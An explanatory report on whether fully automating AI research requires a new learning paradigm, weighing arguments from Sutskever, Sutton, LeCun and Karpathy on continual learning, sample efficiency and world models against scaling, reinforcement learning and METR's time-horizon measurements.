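# Does automating AI research require a new paradigm? Continual learning, sample efficiency and world models

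## What is said to be missing, and what would it mean to automate AI research?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems, which includes proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. These systems are mostly large language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and produce text, code and commands. AI companies already give them much of the day-to-day work. Researchers disagree about whether current kinds of model could take over the rest. Some think these models lack abilities a researcher needs, usually naming learning on the job, learning from few examples, and an internal model of how the world behaves. They believe that supplying these abilities will take a new idea about how machines learn. Others expect more computing power and ordinary engineering to close the gaps, or think that AI research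 can go ahead without closing them.

### How a current model learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights store what the network has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a repeated process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes a mistake, to improve its performance.

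Training a language model begins with pretraining. The network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, and the algorithm compares the prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the weights slightly towards the right answer. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on human ratings of its replies. The stage that grew most in 2025 was reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, credits it with most of that year's progress. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem, for example, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Nobody has to write out an ideal solution. Karpathy points out that nobody knows what the ideal path looks like for a language model, so the model has to find what works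 for it. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, notes that pretraining is still the foundation for the later stages.

After training, the developer fixes the model's weights and releases it, and conversations with users don't change them. Developers could continue training but mostly don't, for practical reasons. Training a network on new material can damage abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen (2026) argues that large pretrained models forget much less than the small networks in earlier studies did; otherwise, training them in successive stages would not work at all. He points instead to the expense and technical difficulty of updating weights often, or differently for different users. Safety testing is another obstacle because many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume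 a single static model, as Stephanie Chan observes in the conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*.

A model with fixed weights can still adapt through its context window, the text it can read at once. It can immediately use a new notation or the results of this morning's experiments if they are in that window. This is called in-context learning, and its effects vanish when the conversation ends unless something saves them. Developers therefore let agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) write notes and reload them later. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), such an agent stored verdicts and corrections on its past work. Using the model Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single trial 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could only search a fixed set of documents. Across the experiments, memory also helped solve 22 of 84 previously unsolved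 tasks, and the notes remained useful when a different model used them. This approach is limited because a model cannot fit arbitrarily many notes into its window.

### Three separate abilities

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience during use, without losing what one knew before. In Lampinen's example, someone who writes a paper with a language model and later starts a follow-up has to put the first paper back into the model's context window, whereas a human co-author would already know where that paper was weak.

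Definitions of continual learning differ on what has to change inside the system. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, gives two. In both, an update rule uses new experience to change the learner. The classical neural-network definition requires the rule to change the model's weights. The wider definition, for language-model agents, lets it change the weights, a saved state such as notes or stored examples, or both. The note-taking agent in *Learning on the Job* already meets the wider definition but not the classical one, because it updates its notes and not its weights.

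Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or per trial. It matters most when trials are scarce, which is true of the most important trials in AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that training runs can take three months or more. A team that does such runs one after another can complete at most four a year, so whoever plans the next run has only a few earlier ones to learn from. Small experiments are far more plentiful, but they may be a poor guide to what works at full scale.

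A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will follow from events and actions. A researcher uses one to guess which of two ideas will work before using any computing power to test them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems made this kind of guess about benchmark results, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Language models therefore have some of this ability, and the dispute is over how much.

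A system could have any one of continual learning, sample efficiency and a world model without the others, though people often conflate them. It might update its weights every night and keep everything it learned, yet still need thousands of examples for each lesson. A model can pick up a new task from three examples in its context window and lose it an hour later. A model with fixed weights might forecast experiments well but learn nothing from a wrong forecast.

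*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) had to address continual learning and sample efficiency separately within one system. Its agents kept learning from a stream of situations that each came only once, so the system stored past attempts and trained on them again. On the one adversarial task the paper reports, what the agents learned through weight updates carried over to later situations better than what they learned in context, and reusing old attempts was critical for sample efficiency. But the abilities do help one another, since a learner that can predict the result of an action may not need to try it. A single advance could therefore improve more than one of them.

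### What counts as a new paradigm

The least novel way to fill a gap is to scale existing methods, with a larger pretraining run or more RL tasks. A more novel way is to stay within deep learning but add a new component, such as a memory module, or change the architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts). The system would still learn by gradually adjusting its weights and then stop learning. The most radical way is to find a new principle of learning. Lampinen suggests a candidate when he asks whether the hard boundary between in-context learning and learning in the weights must be removed. He notes that in animals, the connections between neurons change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime, and the different memory systems overlap. A machine that worked this way would not have a training phase followed by a period of use. Lampinen is not sure such a fundamental change is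 necessary, and thinks combining notes, retrieval and periodic retraining might be enough.

In this report, a paradigm shift means a new principle of learning that more scale or engineering on present methods would not produce. Many writers use the term more broadly. Karpathy lists RL on checkable answers among the "paradigm changes" of 2025, although it trained the same kind of network and its weights still stayed fixed during use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) applies "paradigm-shifting" to the Transformer, the architecture behind all current frontier models, and to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

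In this loose sense, paradigms change every few years in the normal course of work, and someone who believes in scaling could agree that AI needs another one. In the strict sense, saying that AI needs a new paradigm means that the present line of work will run out. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference in usage, and two researchers who agree about every experiment can still give opposite answers. Some cases are awkward even under the strict definition. A model that absorbed each day's notes into its weights overnight would end the split between training and use, which sounds radical, but it would not be a paradigm shift if engineers built it by combining existing methods.

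### How much of the research AI would do

"Automating AI research" is just as elastic. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and rates AI's part in each from 0 (not used) to 5 (autonomous). Three broader degrees are enough for the argument about missing abilities:

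- **AI that assists.** It does parts of the work, perhaps large parts, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces together.
- **AI that completes whole projects under human direction.** A person sets the goal, supervises and approves the result, and the AI does most of what lies between.
- **AI research with no human needed.** The AI also chooses the goals and judges the results.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model, also uses the choice of goals to define the highest level on its scale of AI autonomy in research. AI with "high autonomy" works independently within objectives that people define, while fully autonomous AI identifies research objectives itself.

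Some company targets are hard to classify. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's text has the automated researcher working under human supervision, but Fortune (2026) described it as a system that could set its own research questions, which sounds like research with no human needed.

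*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest definition, under which automation is complete when AI agents develop their successors "without any human direction, execution, review, or authorization". This requires permission as well as ability, since a company whose systems could do everything might still require a person to approve each large training run. The sceptical argument is only about ability. Pistillo and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures from 2026, according to which its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development and works fully autonomously on no measured part of it.

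The distance between directed projects and full automation matters because the remaining human work limits how much the whole process can speed up. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If *p* is 0.9, the speedup cannot exceed tenfold, however fast the AI becomes, because people still do the last tenth at the old speed. A tenfold speedup would still be an enormous change, so a missing ability could rule out full automation and leave room for a great deal of acceleration.

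### The sceptical argument in four premises

Let X be an ability such as continual learning. The case that a lack of X blocks full automation then has four premises:

1. AI research needs X.
2. Current systems lack X.
3. Scale, RL and engineering will not supply X.
4. AI cannot itself find what would supply X.

If all four hold, people will have to find the missing idea before AI research can run without them. If any of the four is false, the lack of X does not block full automation.

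Lampinen considers continual learning very important but doubts that it is necessary for any particular goal. He writes that a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, but that the model may still reach new insights there. OpenAI's machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem, is an extreme case. Pistillo and colleagues report that around 10,000 coordinated agents took 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, which one person would need thousands of years to read. Volume on that scale may substitute for efficient learning. However, no program can check whether an idea deserves a three-month training run the way a computer could check the proof.

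Whether current systems lack a given ability depends partly on the standard used. Anthropic took real research sessions, cut them off just before the researcher went down an unproductive path, and asked its models for a next step. A judge model preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. In a separate set of cases where the human's next step was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Someone who says that models lack research judgment needs to say how much of it the work requires.

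Most of the public argument is about whether scale and engineering will supply what is missing. *Teaching AI to learn*, on the news site Transformer, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved in the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed, and says that an age of scaling has given way to an age of research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence pointing the other way. His company's essay is more cautious about another ability that may be missing, the judgment to choose which problems matter, and calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could produce it.

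Without the last premise, which is easy to overlook, the argument shows only that a person or an AI system must find a new idea. Chan and colleagues list "novel paradigms in AI" among the advances to which AI systems might contribute.

Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70% chance, granted the ones before it, should give the conclusion 0.7⁴, or about 24%. But the sceptics need only one X for which all four premises hold. If three candidate abilities each had a 24% chance, independently of one another, the chance that at least one blocks full automation would be 1 − 0.76³, or about 56%. The abilities overlap, and one discovery might supply several, so on these invented numbers the answer probably lies between 24% and 56%. The calculation also assumes that X means the same thing in every premise. Evidence that research needs *some* learning from experience, combined with evidence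 that models lack the *human* kind, does not establish the first two premises for any single X.

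## Why do some researchers say scaling is no longer enough?

The best-known case against relying on scale comes from Ilya Sutskever, who helped create the approach he now doubts. He co-authored AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and GPT-3, the 2020 language model that convinced companies to build ever larger ones. He explained his argument in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview in which Patel pressed him on several weak points.

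### From scaling back to research

In Sutskever's account, researchers spent 2012 to 2020 trying one idea after another to see what worked. Then GPT-3 and the discovery of scaling laws gave them a recipe: train a larger network with more data and computing power, and it will improve by a predictable amount. A scaling law is a formula for a model's prediction error. In a simple version, the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to C^(−b), where C is the computing power and b is a small constant. If b were 0.05, for example, 100 times the computing power would cut that part of the error by about a fifth, since 100^(−0.05) ≈ 0.79.

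Companies loved the recipe because it carried little risk. A company that bought more chips and data knew it would get a better model, while a research team might find nothing. Sutskever thinks this led everyone to do the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas". He says the period ended in 2025, give or take a year or so, and expects another age of research, "just with big computers".

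One of his reasons is that pretraining requires data, and the supply of data is finite. He also says that training runs are already so large that making them another 100 times larger would certainly make a difference but would not transform everything by itself.

The data shortage is a weaker argument than it looks, because it limits only pretraining on more data. Sutskever acknowledged that Google's Gemini team seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining, and that companies were already scaling RL instead. A scaling law can predict how much a 100-fold increase would reduce a model's error, but nobody has a comparable formula for what a model with a fifth less error could do. So Sutskever's doubt is a judgment from experience, and other experienced people disagree.

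He complained that RL is wasteful because a model uses a lot of compute on very long attempts and learns relatively little from each. He believed that companies now used more compute on RL than on pretraining, though he was relying on what people said on Twitter. He was reluctant to call this scaling at all, and preferred to ask whether there was a more productive way to use the same compute.

### Two students of programming

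Sutskever's more fundamental concern is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", where generalising means handling cases that differ from the training examples. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard benchmarks while their economic effect lagged far behind. He gave the example of a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises and brings back the first, and it can keep alternating between the two.

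He suspects that part of the problem is how companies choose RL tasks. Pretraining required no such choice, because developers used all the data they could get. For RL, someone has to build each set of tasks, and a team that wants good scores at release may take ideas from the benchmarks, perhaps unintentionally. If the model also generalises poorly, its scores will overstate what it can do elsewhere.

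Sutskever explains this with an analogy of two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves all the problems, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said today's models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more.

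The analogy shows how a champion at programming contests could be a mediocre programmer, but it doesn't explain what the second student has. When Patel asked what that student had been doing before the 100 hours, Sutskever answered that the student had "it", and that he had known someone like that as an undergraduate. Patel also suggested that pretraining might amount to 10,000 hours of practice that the developer doesn't have to arrange. If so, both students could have prepared for a long time, and comparing their hours would mean less. Sutskever replied that pretraining has no real human counterpart.

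Patel saw two possible responses to the problem. Developers could keep adding training tasks until they cover taste and judgment as well as contests, which is roughly what believers in scaling propose. Or they could do what Sutskever wants and look for a method that lets a model learn from one kind of task and improve at others.

Sutskever argues that such a method exists. He accepts that evolution prepared people to learn vision and movement quickly, since these mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and those are recent, so he concludes that people may simply have "better machine learning, period". This is suggestive but not conclusive, because evolution may have given people general abilities for language, space or planning that people then reuse for mathematics. Sutskever also acknowledges that neurons may do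 more computation than researchers think, which would make their performance harder to copy.

### What a value function would add

Much of the interview concerns value functions, which could be mistaken for the missing idea. According to Sutskever, RL as companies mostly practise it applies the final score to every one of the thousands of steps in an attempt, so on a long task the model learns nothing until it has proposed a solution.

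A value function estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows that something went wrong without playing the game to the end. For a task that ends in success or failure, the value at any point is the estimated chance of success from there. Suppose that chance is 60% when a model chooses an approach to a math problem, and 20% after it has pursued that approach for a thousand steps. The drop of 40 percentage points can count against the choice before the model finishes the problem.

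Patel objected that such estimates may be hard to learn. He cited the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, in which the range of possible attempts was so wide that the value of a half-finished one was hard to judge. Sutskever called this a lack of faith in deep learning. He thinks people have a very robust value function and that emotions help to shape it. As evidence, he recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he needed hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

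One recalled case is weak evidence, and Sutskever does not base his conclusion on it. He said that anything a developer can do with a value function can also be done without one, "just more slowly". So, on his account, value functions would make the current recipe more efficient, but a different principle explains how humans generalise.

When Patel asked what that was, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. He would say only that people are proof that it can be done. He said he hopes to build a system like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", which starts out knowing little and learns each job by doing it. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

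### How much compute a new idea needs

If the next advance is an idea, a small laboratory might find it. In support, Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet was trained on two graphics processors (GPUs). The original transformer experiments each used between 8 and 64 GPUs from 2017, which he estimated was equivalent to about two of today's. He concluded that building the best system takes enormous compute, but showing that an idea is right may not.

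Patel replied that researchers came to trust the transformer gradually, as they tested it at larger and larger scales. He asked how a company with 50 ideas and less compute would know which was the next transformer. Public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone at $5–6 billion a year, while Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever answered that larger companies spread their compute over many projects and products, and that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others that an idea worked.

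Patel has the better of this exchange, I think most readers would agree, at least on the history.

AlexNet and the transformer are famous because they worked, but nobody keeps a list of the small experiments that looked just as promising and then failed at scale.

### What he later clarified

In the interview, Patel described a future in which the other companies' approach "stalls out", and Sutskever accepted the phrase, though he added that those companies could still earn stupendous revenue. Many people took him to mean that progress was about to stop. A 28 November update to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he corrected this on X, saying that scaling the current technology will keep bringing improvements and will not stall, but that "something important" will still be missing.

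The correction makes his position more plausible but much harder to test, because continued progress is no longer evidence against it. His corrected position is also compatible with a great deal of automated research.

### Sutton, LeCun and Karpathy

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, goes further than Sutskever. He proposed temporal-difference learning, a way to learn value estimates like those described above. Supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, but he does not think language models follow its advice. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed.

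Language models are very good at imitating people, but in Rich Sutton's view they cannot evaluate their own output or truly explore and discover, and they stop learning once deployed (钟, 2026, *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*). He wants to rebuild the method on new ideas rather than patch it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he and Javed call synthetic data (computer-generated training data) "a big mistake".

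Sutton and Javed base this on what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is only an approximation that it has to keep updating. Sutskever worries that models get too little out of their data, but if Sutton and Javed are right, even a model that learned perfectly from a fixed dataset would fall behind once it stopped learning.

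Their planned design is called OaK, for Options and Knowledge. An option is a course of action that takes some time, such as walking to a door, rather than a single movement. The agent learns from its own experience to predict what each option leads to, and uses those predictions to plan. Such an agent would have no separate training phase, so OaK is a clear candidate for a paradigm shift in the strict sense. Sutskever's position is harder to classify, because he talks of an undiscovered principle but also says there is nothing deep learning can't do.

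Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, argues that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that machines need world models learned largely from video and other sensory data. Sutskever credits him with observing that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever only partly accepts the example, because a teenager already has excellent eyesight, which may come from evolution.

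Andrej Karpathy is the most moderate of the four. In an October interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), he predicts a "decade of agents" because current models still have cognitive deficits. He calls reinforcement learning terrible but says everything else is much worse, which is consistent with his crediting it two months later with most of the year's progress. His timetable implies years of further work, which need not include a new principle of learning.

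Even people at companies that scale heavily often expect to need something more. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), which collects such statements, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that the company puts about half its effort into scaling, and the OpenAI cofounder John Schulman as saying "it's hard to know what we need". It also points out that anyone who thought GPT-4 needed no further ideas would have missed reasoning models and tool use. These count as new paradigms in a loose sense, but both came from people who were already building language models, so they give little support to the view that the present line of work will run out.

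### What the new companies have shown

SSI's public statements have grown more confident without becoming more specific. In July 2025 it told its staff and investors "we know what to do" (SSI, 2025). In the November interview, Sutskever spoke more cautiously of promising ideas that he wanted to investigate. In July 2026 the company announced that its research was "worth scaling" and that money from the chipmaker Nvidia would let it multiply its compute by ten within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). It had no product or revenue. The plan is consistent with Sutskever's view that a proven idea would need more compute, but outsiders cannot tell whether SSI has proved one.

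In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total SSI had raised at $7 billion and reported an investor's remark that its first model would come out within days. Unnamed experts guessed that the model could update its weights while reading a document. That would be important if true, but no release had come to light by early December. In an undated forecast, FutureSearch gave an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, and a 42% chance that it would still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

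Oak Lab is younger and so far known mainly for its goal. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, and Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, both describe an agent that would run on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. The founders want it to have a trillion parameters and learn in real time. They also say that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", and base this on continual backpropagation, an algorithm they developed earlier.

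Other well-known researchers have made similar moves. David Silver, Sutton's former student and a leader of the AlphaGo project, has started a company that is also betting on reinforcement learning, according to 钟. *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Thore Graepel has launched Metis Reasoning in London and is said to be raising a large funding round. These departures show that some very able people doubt the current approach enough to stake their careers on an alternative, but they are not evidence that any alternative works.

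The founders also have a financial interest in the claim. A company with less compute than OpenAI can raise billions more easily if investors believe that ideas matter more than compute. Sequoia, which hosted Sutton and Javed's podcast appearance, has invested in SSI. The large companies have the opposite interest, and Sutskever has worked for both kinds of company. When he was OpenAI's chief scientist, Patel interviewed him and titled one chapter "New ideas are overrated". Still, Sutskever appears to believe what he says. He says he turned down Meta's offer to buy SSI when the company was raising money at a $32 billion valuation.

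### Which claims can 2026 test?

Progress has continued since the interview, so anyone who read it as a forecast that progress would stop has been wrong so far. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta that were still making gains in July, including on OpenAI's own index of self-improvement. Patel (2026) gave *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a September discussion with Schulman and two other researchers, the subtitle "We're nowhere near the ceiling". Both are compatible with Sutskever's corrected position.

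Sutton's claim that language models cannot discover anything has held up less well. OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem without a human proof to imitate. Sutton could reply that a proof checker did the evaluating, and the result does not refute his narrower claim that models cannot evaluate for themselves.

The evidence on Sutskever's suspicion about benchmarks is mixed. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, which is hard to reconcile with a model that is good only at tests. However, Anthropic could have trained Claude on many tasks resembling its own research. Claude would then be like the first student, but with more hours of practice in more subjects, and Sutskever could be right about generalisation even though the model is useful. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what was in the training data, which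 companies rarely disclose.

Other claims cannot be tested yet. Counting from the interviews, Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years falls between 2030 and 2045, and Karpathy's decade ends in 2035. Testing the prediction about 100 times more scale would require a definition of "transformed" and a comparison in which only the scale changed, but developers change the recipe with almost every model. Sutton's "quarter of intelligence" has no unit of measurement.

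Sutskever's claim that "something important" is missing is the hardest to check, because he has not said what a system without it will be unable to do. He could make the claim testable without revealing his method by naming a skill and a number of hours of practice in which a person can learn it but a scaled-up language model cannot.

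## Why do others expect scaling and reinforcement learning to suffice?

Someone can agree with Sutskever that people learn better than today's models and still expect scaling and reinforcement learning (RL) to be enough. Larger models and more RL might shrink the gap or make up for it. Supporters rely on several mechanisms, and any one could fail while the others worked.

### How the present recipe could fill the gaps

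RL on long and varied tasks may teach general skills. A model that works for hours on a program has to plan, notice when something has gone wrong and try another approach, and those skills are useful in almost any long project. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect gains to accelerate for this reason. They argue that once a model can plan and correct itself well enough for tasks of several weeks, it should manage tasks of several months too.

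Learning to correct its own mistakes lets a model finish much longer tasks. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of its steps, and any mistake it doesn't fix makes the task fail. Without self-correction, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. If it learns to catch and repair nine out of ten mistakes, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps.

A reader of Todd's essay objected that people don't work this way, since a junior developer who can build a major feature with little supervision isn't necessarily ready to guide a project of a million lines of code. I think this is a good objection, because in the arithmetic a long task is just a longer chain of the same steps, while large projects involve decisions that small ones don't.

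Training on long contexts may also teach a model how to learn within them. To finish a long task, the model has to use what it read near the start, so training rewards it for adapting to new information. In the same way, GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples came from training on next-token prediction. Patel made that comparison in a December 2025 essay, reposted in full in Grilo (2026), *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually too, with some early success that every company then copies and improves.

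Frequent releases could partly substitute for continual learning. A developer can collect records of what one model did well and badly, and train the next model on them. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. At that pace, an agent might need to keep a lesson in its notes for only a few months before training could build it into a successor's weights. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested a more ambitious version to Patel. Specialised agents would do jobs and send what they learned back to a central model, which would learn from it in batches.

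This would suit lessons that many users share. A lesson that matters to only one customer is less likely to be included, and that customer may not want competitors to have it. An AI company that trains models on its own research records avoids the concern about competitors because it owns both.

Finally, broad knowledge reduces how much a model has to learn on the job. A new employee may need weeks to learn a programming library that a model already knows from pretraining. Even Patel, who doubts that developers can prepare models for most jobs in advance, accepts that training them to use common tools such as browsers and terminals makes sense.

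### What the companies expect

Dario Amodei sees some evidence against Patel's pessimism about continual learning, but he has more recently spoken mostly about the overall pace of progress. In a June 2026 interview, summarised in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), he described progress as a smooth exponential. He estimated that AI already added 20–30% to research and development productivity, and said this figure was growing exponentially. He expected no single moment when self-improvement would suddenly run out of control. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reports that by September he was calling the exponential a "warning sign".

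OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which leaves little time to discover, test and scale a new principle of learning. The company is presumably counting on methods it already has, or on ideas it hasn't published.

Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon, but not necessarily from scaling alone. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and now expects it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. But 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that Google DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome, and Hassabis has said that scaling takes up only about half of its effort.

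John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, was more cautious in September's discussion with Patel. He said that each new model catches up with people in some areas and amazes users for about a month, until they find areas where its judgment is weaker or where it can't check its own work. He thinks this cycle could repeat many times, and finds it hard to predict how many.

### How long a task can models complete?

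The best-known evidence that scaling and reinforcement learning keep working comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. Models tend to succeed on the short tasks and fail on the long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon.

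In the usual form of this curve, a model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*. A horizon of ten hours therefore means that the model has an even chance of success on a task that takes people ten hours. It does not mean that the model works for ten hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

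Time horizons have grown faster since 2024. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR revised its measure in January 2026, adding longer tasks, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, uses the new estimates and reports that horizons have doubled every four months since 2024, or every three months if only 2025 models are counted.

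In January, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, then predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her prediction already looked much too low.

METR's latest results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The periods in the table overlap and METR changed its tasks over time, so small differences between the rows mean little.

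| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend (Greenblatt) | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 (Greenblatt) | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, to August (Greenblatt) | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| 2024 and 2025 (*METR Time Horizons*) | 4 months | 8 times |
| 2025 only (*METR Time Horizons*) | 3 months | 16 times |
| November 2026 update (Faisal) | 3.6 months | 10 times |

### How far to trust the measurements

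The full title of METR's update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Few were still hard for the strongest models, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update adds much longer tasks, but METR mostly had to estimate how long people would need for them, because timing experts on week-long tasks is slow and expensive.

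METR's estimate of the growth rate is more robust than its estimates of individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. The doubling time could still be biased if METR had stronger experts attempt the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

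Some of the earlier acceleration in time horizons may come from measuring them in human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for models rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model could go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with a much smaller improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This effect can't explain the most recent doublings, because current models are far above that range.

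The time horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the graph covers only software tasks and that a 50% success rate does not show whether a model is reliable. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success but only one hour at 80%. How reliable a model needs to be depends on the work. A model that fails half the time may be useful to a researcher who can check its results quickly, but nobody would start a three-month training run with a 50% chance of failure.

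### Will growth slow when RL stops being cheap?

Some people who find the trend impressive still expect it to slow. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, because the fast growth came from a one-off opportunity to scale up RL. RL started with a tiny share of training compute, so companies could multiply RL compute many times at little extra cost.

Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 1. Increasing RL tenfold raises the total only from 101 to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100. From then on, RL compute can grow only slightly faster than the company's total compute, which has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as time horizons grew before 2024.

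Patel makes the related complaint that people use the prestige of pretraining's scaling laws to justify optimism about RL, which has no comparable public trend. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that RL compute would have to grow about a millionfold to give an improvement like that from one GPT generation to the next. Greenblatt also saw no very large jumps in 2025 despite big increases in RL.

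The slowdown had not shown up in METR's 50% trend by November 2026. If Sutskever was right that companies were already spending more compute on RL than on pretraining in late 2025, the slowdown should have begun by now. The 80% horizons looked less impressive in early 2026. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* thought these horizons had returned to their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model, and Todd found Opus 4.6 on the 80% trend or slightly below it.

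Continued growth doesn't prove that RL is still responsible for it, either. Companies may be letting models use more compute on each answer, and AI systems may be helping to build their successors. According to METR's study of Anthropic, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this help accounts for most of a recent speed-up there. If progress now depends on AI's own research, RL could reach diminishing returns without slowing the trend. Even if RL gave only a temporary boost, it would still have moved the field forward, because two years of 3.5-month doublings leave horizons about ten times longer than two years at the old pace.

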